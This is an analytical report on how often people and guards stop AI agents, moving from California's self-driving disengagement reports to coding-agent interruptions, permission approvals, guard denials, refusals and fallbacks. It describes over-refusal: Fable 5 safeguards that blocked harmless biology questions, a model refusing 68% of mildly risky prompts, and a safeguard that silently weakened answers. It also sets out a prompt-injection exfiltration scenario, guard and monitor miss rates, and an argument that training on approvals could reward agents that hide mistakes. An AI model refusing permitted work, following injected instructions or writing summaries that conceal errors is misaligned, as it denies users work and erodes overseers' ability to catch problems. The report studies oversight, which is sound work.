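The disengagement rate also depends on the purpose of the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a trial of a newly developed component is likely to produce a different rate from a trial of a finished system. A company that road-tests its least reliable software to find faults will look worse than one that mostly retests what already works.

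The reports also left out a lot of driving. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which ran the scheme, explains in *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) that companies did not have to report testing on private roads, in other states or in simulation. Commercial service was also exempt. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), but its 2025 disengagement rate covers only 3.3 million miles of testing. Once a company puts its most reliable cars into commercial service, its disengagement rate covers only the cars it is still testing.

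Zoox reported only 20 disengagements in 2025, so allowing for chance, its true average could be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. Even the low end is better than Waymo's figure, but the reports don't include enough information to tell whether the car, the driver or the route explains the difference.

The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis". Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use them as a leading example of a mistake that they think people also make with other deployed AI systems. Companies collect data to comply with a rule or to monitor a system, and readers then use it to compare systems. Lin and colleagues argue that a fair comparison requires an event that reflects the ability in question, and systems with comparable exposure, working conditions and methods of recording.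 Dividing disengagements by miles corrects only for the amount of driving.

### Disengagements and crashes

Crash records offer a rough check on the rankings. In the 2021 reports, Cruise came second in the state, ahead of Waymo. Both companies then ran driverless cars in San Francisco. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, calculated how often those cars crashed between March 2022 and August 2023. Waymo's cars had 14 crashes in about 995,000 miles, or 14.1 per million miles. Cruise's had 44 in about 727,000 miles, or roughly 60 per million. Human Uber drivers in the city had reported 15.5 per million in 2020.

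Waymo and Cruise had both reported thousands of miles between disengagements, but Cruise's driverless cars later crashed about four times as often per mile as Waymo's. Waymo's low disengagement rate may well have reflected competence, whereas Cruise's was a poor guide to how its cars would perform without a safety driver. Chen and Shladover considered the driverless samples too small to establish whether the cars were safer than human drivers, and many of the crashes were minor or someone else's fault. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because Cruise had 44 crashes to Waymo's 14 despite driving fewer miles.

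A count of takeovers misses some problems. Federal regulators investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked too hard and other vehicles hit them from behind. A test driver has no obvious reason to take over from a car that has already stopped. Driverless cars also stalled in traffic lanes and blocked emergency vehicles. According to the State Assembly's paper, the DMV learned of such incidents only through social media and news reports.

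Crash records cannot easily show how many takeovers were necessary. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* cites an early finding of one accident for every 178 disengagements. This could mean that nearly all the takeovers were false alarms, or that nearly all of them prevented accidents. As Chen and Shladover note, a crash that a test driver prevents leaves no crash report to count. They cite an analysis by Song and colleagues in which 68% of disengagements occurred in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. If that were true of disengagements in general, most takeovers would be necessary, but Song and colleagues studied the events that lead up to crashes, where takeovers are probably more urgent than usual.

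Takeovers can also come too late. Chen and Shladover examined 145 crashes of supervised self-driving cars, and in 26 of them the autonomous mode had been switched off just before impact. Each of these could have counted as a disengagement, just like a takeover that prevented a crash.

### What California requires instead

California abolished the disengagement report on 28 April 2026, when it adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles. Companies had asked for this, arguing that the rate was no longer a meaningful measure of safety and that crash rates were more direct, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* adds that disengagements include cases in which someone switches the system off for "voluntary or routine reasons". The companies had an obvious interest in dropping an embarrassing number, but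 independent researchers had made similar criticisms. Chen and Shladover, for instance, thought the definition was too imprecise to produce uniform reports.

Several narrower counts replace the old one. A company must now report each time a driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the car from driving itself reliably. It must also report an "immobilisation", which is when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, either in person or remotely. Hard braking counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared (roughly half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second.

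The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out who must report what. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, if the car needs a person ready to take over |
| Immobilisations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, if the car is driverless |
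| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Collisions | Within days, and monthly | Within days, and monthly | Within days, and monthly |

Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours.

The new system is better because it covers cars in commercial service and separates events that the old count combined. Whether an event counts as an immobilisation is also fairly hard to dispute, because it depends on whether the car started moving again by itself.

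The system-failure report still leaves room for judgement. A test driver might take over because the car is about to pass too close to a cyclist, even though every component is working as designed. Previously, this counted as a disengagement if safety required the takeover, but under the new rules it counts only if the company regards the misjudgement as a malfunction. The change should remove many false alarms from the figures, but it could also remove some takeovers in which the driver noticed a real problem.

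The hard-braking report has a precise threshold but applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Most of San Francisco's streets have limits of 25 mph or less, according to Chen and Shladover, so the report will omit much of the hard braking in the city where companies have done most of their testing.

### One organisation over time

Comparing an organisation with its own past avoids some of these difficulties, because a company is likely to define disengagements and train its drivers in much the same way from one year to the next. The halving of Waymo's rate in 2018 was therefore better evidence of progress than a rate half that of another company would have been.

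Reporting conditions can still change within one organisation. English hospitals filed 66,931 incident reports in total from 2003 to 2005, but were filing over a million a year by the time of Howell and colleagues' study. The number rose because staff had started using a new reporting system, not because the hospitals had become dozens of times more dangerous.

Nuro's figures are harder to interpret. Its disengagements rose from 103 in 2024 to 244 in 2025, although it drove a quarter fewer miles, so its rate more than tripled. That is far too large a change to be chance. Consumer Watchdog presented it as evidence that the technology was not ready for the robotaxi service Nuro was preparing with Uber and the car maker Lucid. That may be right, but a company preparing a new service may also test a new vehicle or move to harder streets, as Waymo did in 2021. Nuro's reports had to describe where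 and under what conditions each disengagement happened. Those descriptions, combined with mileage for each vehicle and type of road, would show whether the rate had also risen for the same vehicle on the same kind of street.

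## Rates observed in deployed agents

Most published rates for AI agents come from the companies that sell the agents. These companies have far more data than anyone else, but they choose what to count and what to release, and they often leave out the sample size or the dates. Rates for coding agents are the best documented, partly because Stanford researchers have checked some company figures against public logs.

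### How often people interrupt

In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run with every action approved automatically more often, over 40% of the time by 750 sessions compared with about 20% for users with fewer than 50. These figures cover interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

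Anthropic suggests that experienced users interrupt more often mainly because they supervise differently. A new user who approves each action in advance rarely needs to interrupt, because she can reject a bad action at the prompt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the higher rate is a sign of active monitoring. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action.

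The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. Someone who joined in September had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published the study. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing heavy users with light ones, rather than from people changing their behavior as they gained experience.

Longer turns could also explain the increase. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found that a novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12. If the number of actions per prompt differs in the same way between new and experienced users, new users interrupt about once every 100 actions and experienced users about once every 133. The comparison is rough, because the analysis rated people's knowledge of the task,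 not their experience with the tool. But the rate per turn could nearly double without anyone watching the agent more closely.

Rates in the public logs are similar. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent had written, and the rate was stable over time. Their sample includes only open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The sample probably also understates interruptions, because the tool does not save a session if the user abandons the agent's work entirely.

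### Why people and agents stop

The table sets the agent's most common reasons for stopping beside those of users, which come from a sample of 500,000 interruptions.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add context or correct the agent | 32% |
| To collect test results or diagnostics | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or overdoing it | 17% |
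| To ask what a vague request meant | 13% | The user could manage alone from there | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access it lacked | 12% | The user preferred to do the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To get a go-ahead before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The listed reasons account for 92% of the agent's stops but only 68% of the interruptions. No listed reason for interrupting is that the agent was about to do something dangerous, though such cases may be among the corrections or the 32% of interruptions without a listed reason. If the mix of reasons is the same for all users, even experienced users interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns, and safety can be the motive in only some of those.

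People using web-browsing agents step in for similar reasons. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, participants intervened when the agent chose the wrong filter in a product search or got stuck in a loop. Others noticed a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, only when they saw the agent going against it. The interventions closest to a safety stop came from participants who took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they could not undo, particularly on tasks where the agent had failed before.

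Anthropic lists several limits to its study. The data cover one company's models over a few months, and Claude Code is overwhelmingly a tool for software engineering. Software is unusually easy to supervise because a user can run the code and see whether it works. Lawyers or doctors might supervise an agent quite differently. Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking its work against the underlying sessions.

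### How often agents ask

Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. Overall, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain, but adds that it may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

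Baumann and colleagues found the opposite order, with Claude Code asking for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. They were surprised that this was so far below Anthropic's figure. The gap probably comes from a difference in definition. Baumann and colleagues seem to have counted only the times the agent used a built-in tool for asking the user questions, whereas Anthropic used a classifier to determine from the session why the agent had stopped. A count of tool uses would miss a question written in the reply itself, such as "Should I go ahead?"

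An agent's question is only useful if someone is there to answer it. In a separate sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that 73% had some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People therefore seem to be less involved in complex tasks, on which Claude Code asks the most questions, although the two findings come from different sets of users.

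### Permission prompts and plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. The article does not say how many prompts or plans it counted, or over what period. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate for permission prompts, so the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%. The agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, users may have become less careful, or the two articles may have used different samples.

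An approval rate of 97% isn't enough to tell whether users approve by reflex. If 97 out of 100 proposed actions are fine, a perfectly attentive user will also approve 97. Anthropic thinks the rate means that many users approve by reflex, which may be true, but confirming it would take other evidence.

In *How We Decide When an Agent Hands Off to a Human*, Fitkin reports a 96% approval rate across 1,284 reviewed runs of a compliance system that Metacto, the consultancy he co-founded, built for a client. He treats a high approval rate as evidence that a type of task is ready to run without review. He also warns that reviewers who can't follow an agent's reasoning start to approve its work without checking it, which would also produce a high rate.

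The 39% for plans shows that users do not approve everything. A plan sets out what the agent will do, and users care more about that than about the details of execution that permission prompts usually cover. In its analysis of expertise, Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session but only 20% of the execution decisions. Plans are also rare enough to read properly. The logs that Baumann and colleagues collected contain 2,966 plans, about one for every six sessions.

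Those logs also support the high rejection rate. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last thing the agent did was present a plan. That is roughly 1,000 to 1,500 interruptions, depending on whether one counts only Claude Code or all the agents in the data. Users therefore stopped the agent after 35% to 51% of plans, a range that includes Anthropic's 39%.

### What guards block

OpenAI has published figures for a guard called Auto-review, which checks the actions of its coding agent, Codex. The agent normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run commands but can't reach the internet. The guard reviews any action that would go outside. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions from use within OpenAI:

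- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so nobody had to approve them.
- 720 went to the guard, which approved 713 and denied 7.
- After 4 of the 7 denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

Under manual approval, all 720 would have stopped the agent until a person responded. The guard reduced the number of stops to 3, a factor of 240. Trębacz and colleagues put the typical reduction at about 200-fold and warn that the ratios depend on the task and on how the user sets up the sandbox.

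OpenAI's guard denied about 1% of the actions it reviewed, or 0.07% of all actions. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of their prompts, about three times the guard's rate. Even so, in the trial with 1,053 testers, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than Claude Code's own guard. Most rejections in everyday use were presumably for reasons other than danger, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach.

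Gusto, a payroll software company and Anthropic customer, had at least one guard denial in about 10% of its Claude Code sessions from mid-May 2026. False alarms alone could produce a rate like that, although Anthropic calls it evidence that the guard is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its own employees, the guard wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A typical session has about four turns of ten actions each. If the guard checks all 40 actions and wrongly blocks each with a probability of 0.4%, 15% of sessions will have at least one false alarm. If it checks only half of them, because file reads and routine edits skip the check, 8% will.

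Anthropic has improved the guard since that test, so its false-alarm rate may now be lower. Someone would have to read Gusto's denied actions to find out how many of them were dangerous.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm agents did under manual approval and under the guard. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the guard. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

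These rates cover only flagged sessions, and most sessions are never flagged, so they are not the rates of harm in ordinary use. They also don't show which mode had less harm per session, because Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode. In the invented example below, the percentages match Anthropic's, but harm per session is about 50% more common with the guard.

| | Manual approval | Guard |
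|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 96 (2.4%) |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.096% |

The flagging rates could easily differ. Sessions with the guard tend to run longer without a break, which gives the safety systems more actions to flag. Those systems may also flag attempts that the guard then blocks. Each session flagged this way would enter the data as harmless and lower the guard's percentage. The drop would partly reflect harm the guard prevented, but the percentage would still not measure harm per session.

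Users also chose which mode to work in, because the guard was not yet the default. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users did so, the manual sessions included more chances to do serious damage, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The guard could instead look worse than it is if users turned it on for their longest and most ambitious jobs.

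The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the guard. The trial with paid testers is stronger evidence because the people and the guard judged the same commands.

### Handoffs in customer service

In August 2026 Salesforce, whose Agentforce product lets businesses build their own AI agents, published its *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026). The report states that AI customer service agents passed 32% of cases to human staff, and that this rate held steady between February 2025 and April 2026 while the number of chats grew greatly. It also states that agents solved seven in ten chats without human help. Fitkin points out that the two figures add up to 102% and concludes that they have different denominators. A simpler explanation is that Salesforce rounded 68% to seven in ten.

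If that is right, Salesforce may be counting every chat that did not reach a human as solved, even if the customer gave up. Salesforce does not define either term. Willing (2026), in *Salesforce Says Agentforce Adoption Is Accelerating*, lists unclear measures of success among the things that could keep such agents from improving customers' experience.

The sample includes only businesses that had agents in use in every month of the period, so it excludes companies that tried an agent and dropped it, as well as those that started after February 2025. Salesforce does not say how many businesses remained.

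The steady rate may also hide a lot of change. The average agent went from two skills to six during 2025. Suppose a shop's agent only tracks parcels at first and escalates 32% of chats. A year later it escalates 20% of parcel chats, but a third of its chats are now about refunds, and it escalates 56% of those. The overall rate is still 32%, even though the agent has become much better at its original job. Fitkin therefore recommends breaking the rate down by type of task. Fitkin also regards a rate near zero on consequential work as a warning that the agent is not escalating cases it should.

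### Refusals and fallbacks

Figures for how often agents refuse real work are hard to find. The nearest equivalent is the fallback rate for Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. In what Anthropic calls a fallback, an automatic classifier detects a risky request about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and the system passes the request to a less capable model and tells the user. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions.

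The rate depends heavily on the subject, which the average does not show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when the safeguards interfered. To lower the score that much, they must have affected at least 38% of the questions. A chemistry student would have run into the safeguards far more often than an accountant.

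Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in the company's tests two months after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first, then retrained the classifier to allow harmless ones, such as a request to interpret a lab result. It checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests. If those checks were sound, the rate fell because there were fewer false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports a similar change for cybersecurity, with some users expected to see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session.

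Some restrictions don't show up in a customer's count of refusals and fallbacks. Fortune (2026) reported that another of Fable 5's safeguards weakened the model's answers with no notice to the user. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Research on ordinary chatbots shows why refusal rates are hard to measure even when refusals are visible. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied logs from 15 models, most of them now old, and found that the same model sometimes refused one prompt and answered another that was almost identical. One model, Llama-2-13b-chat, refused 68% of the prompts with even slight signs of risky content. Two AI judges disagreed in 11% of cases about whether a reply was a refusal. If real refusals make up only a few per cent of normal traffic, even a much smaller disagreement could badly distort the measured rate.

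Refusals also change what users do next. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, but in one data set some users kept retrying the request. A refusal rate per turn therefore partly reflects how patient the users are, because users who leave reduce the number of turns and users who retry can produce several refusals from one disagreement.

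### Why there is no single normal rate

The table gives the main rates for stop signals. "Not given" means that the publisher did not release the size of the sample.

| Stop signal | Rate | Out of all | Sample and period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user interrupts | 5% | Turns | Claude Code, late 2025 to early 2026; size not given | Anthropic |
| Experienced user interrupts | About 9% | Turns | Same | Anthropic |
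| Open-source developer interrupts | 3.5–5.2% | Turns | Claude Code, part of almost 18,000 sessions, to September 2026 | Baumann and colleagues |
| Agent asks for clarification | 3.0–3.2% | Turns | Same | Baumann and colleagues |
| User rejects an action | 3% | Permission prompts | Claude Code, published August 2026; size not given | Anthropic |
| User rejects a plan | 39% | Plans presented | Same | Anthropic |
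| Reviewer withholds approval | 4% | Reviewed runs | One compliance system, 1,284 runs; dates not given | Fitkin |
| Guard denies an action | About 1% | Actions leaving the sandbox | Codex within OpenAI, published April 2026; illustrative | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Guard denies an action | 0.07% | Actions | Same | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Guard denies at least one action | About 10% | Sessions | Gusto, from mid-May 2026; size not given | Anthropic |
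| Agent hands over to a human | 32% | Customer chats, presumably | Agentforce, February 2025 to April 2026; size not given | Salesforce |
| System falls back to a weaker model | Under 5% | Sessions | Claude Fable 5, June 2026; size not given | Anthropic, via Forrester |

The rates run from 0.07% to 39%, and much of that spread comes from whether they are counted per action, per turn or per session. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million GitHub Copilot coding sessions from the first week of June 2026. The median session had 3 turns, but one in ten had 15 or more. If users interrupt 5% of turns at random, 14% of 3-turn sessions and 54% of 15-turn sessions will contain an interruption. Sessions also averaged 28 to 34 actions at weekends, compared with 23 to 29 on weekdays. A team that counted guard denials per session could therefore see its rate rise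 by about a fifth every weekend, even if the rate per action stayed the same.

The overall interruption rate also depends on the mix of users. If half of a company's turns come from new users and half from experienced ones, and they interrupt at Anthropic's rates of 5% and 9%, the overall rate is 7%. If the company then gives the agent to many more staff and new users account for 80% of turns, the rate drops to 5.8% without anyone changing their behaviour. Harder work has the opposite effect, since both people and agents stop more often on complex tasks.

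Product design determines which difficulties become stop signals. Liu and colleagues found that a tool call failed in 9% of turns, for example because a command returned an error, and that the agent retried on its own. A more cautious product could have the agent ask for help after each failure, which would make the escalation rate far higher with the same model and tasks.

A change in defaults can also make a published rate out of date. Anthropic measured the 5% and 9% while Claude Code still asked new users to approve each action. On 14 August 2026, the company began making the guard the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. New users now have fewer prompts to answer, so they may interrupt more often than the 5% measured in February.

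## Experiments on whether people stop an agent when they should

Experiments can measure the detection rate that usage logs leave out, because the researchers plant the problems and know how many there are.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a large experiment of this kind in August 2026, in the article announcing that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew the study was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

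The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's guard blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Both stopped 137 commands, the guard alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped 6, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Guard blocked | Guard allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

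The testers rejected only 5% of the commands that the guard wrongly allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding their judgement to the guard's would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the guard's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many prompts stop paying attention to new ones. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to make the swap, or how many testers were in each group. If the timing was not random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also cannot be the main reason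 the overall rate was low, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The design gives a direct estimate of the detection rate, and with this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. But Anthropic did not publish how often testers rejected harmless prompts, and testers who rejected 13.6% of all prompts at random would have produced the same result.

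We can be much less sure that the figure applies to developers doing their own work. The testers had nothing to lose if a command wiped the files, and some may have assumed that they couldn't do real damage in a paid study. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read the prompt. But knowing that the study was an evaluation should have made the testers more careful. The trial probably understates how well people protect their own projects, but their detection rate would have to be more than six times higher than the testers' to match the guard's.

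Anthropic also sells the guard and published the trial to justify making the guard the default. That is a reason to check how it performs on commands that other people choose.

### What the guard missed

The day after Anthropic's article appeared, Willison wrote that he accepted its main conclusion, because "confirmation fatigue is real". But he pointed out that the guard would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

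Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file it reads. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the guard on. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He imagined a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a second package to download some files before running the tests. The second package secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. The command looks like routine setup, so a person reading the prompt would have little reason to reject it, and Willison could not see how a guard would stop it either. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing the attack.

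In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an earlier version of the guard and got a far worse result. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. The guard missed 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that it did not review edits to project files, which made up 37% of all actions that changed something. Even among the actions it did review, it missed 70% of those that went too far and wrongly flagged 32% of the acceptable ones.

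Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the different tasks. Anthropic has also strengthened the guard since, and it then missed 7% of a set of attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, down from 12%. A detection rate therefore depends heavily on which problems the researchers plant, presumably for people as well as guards. The testers' 13.6% is for clearly dangerous commands, and they might have caught even fewer ambiguous ones.

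### People who were asked about the right actions

People in an independent experiment did much better than Anthropic's testers but still let many unwanted actions through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

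One group of participants approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the day began.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
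| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The middle column is the most relevant to escalation counts. The model escalated all seven excessive actions and only three legitimate ones, so most of the prompts deserved a refusal. An escalation log would have shown a perfect detection rate, even though participants approved 46% of the excessive actions.

The third group did worst because they rarely made a firm decision in advance. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when the assistant asked. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

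Some of these approvals were reasonable. Among participants who reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call the user had not requested but might well have welcomed. Only 21% let it make the public post. The day was also scripted, with no real money or messages at stake.

A detection rate of 60% is more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. The most likely reasons are that the prompts described each action in plain language, excessive actions appeared often rather than once and unexpectedly, and the session ended after 18 actions. An operator therefore can't assume that a detection rate from one product holds for another.

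### Checking without finding

People can also work hard at oversight and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 programmers six short tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

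Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came without a targeted check. A dashboard that counted extra checks would have shown active oversight in 92% of cases. But many of those checks were reruns of the supplied example or requests for the agent to review its own work, which might not expose the defect.

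Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

Detection rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Feedback may make people better reviewers, but participants may also have worked out that the study contained traps, as one of them said. A visible failure may have had a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is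 weak evidence that a single success makes people relax. Detection also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so other defects would have produced a different average.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised them through a plan, but people were not much better at correcting such an action once it was visible. A team that adopts plans might therefore see fewer interruptions because its agents take fewer actions that need interrupting.

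People supervising an agent can also do better than people working alone. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 participants dealt with websites designed to manipulate them, either alone or while watching recordings of OpenAI's web agent, Operator. With Operator, the share who avoided a harmful pre-selected setting rose from 33% to 80%, and the share who avoided a trick question rose from 45% to 82%. Part of the improvement came from the agent itself, which avoided many of the manipulations when tested without supervision and stopped to ask about others. However, participants watching the agent narrowed their attention to the path it took and became less aware of the manipulation.

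### Approval in real projects

Approval habits may take months to form, so laboratory sessions of an hour or so may miss them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents in open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenths, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

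Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the data best, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose also wrote fewer comments. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that the agents may have improved.

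In a survey of 201 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who were more aware of the risks were no more careful.

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An approval rate leaves out actions that ran without a prompt. If the users most tired of prompts are the ones who turn them off, the rate covers only users still willing to answer and may make oversight look healthier than it is.

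### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that there is a more basic problem than user fatigue, which is that "oversight degrades the overseer". A good overseer has to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and judge critically whether it should continue. People keep these skills by using them, but an agent does the work and leaves the person to approve it. The more capable the agent, the less practice the person gets, and the less prepared they are for the rare case when they are needed.

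They add that the agents could also get worse, because developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and may train on it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries over agents that expose their mistakes.

Some of the evidence for lost skills comes from studies of people doing tasks other than supervising AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, which raised concern about a loss of skill, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot. They also rely on experiments with older kinds of automation, including the supervision of drones, and on "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 essay by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Applying this evidence to AI agents is an argument by analogy.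 The analogy is plausible because the supervisor's job is similar, but a doctor's ability to spot polyps and a developer's ability to judge a shell command may fade at different speeds.

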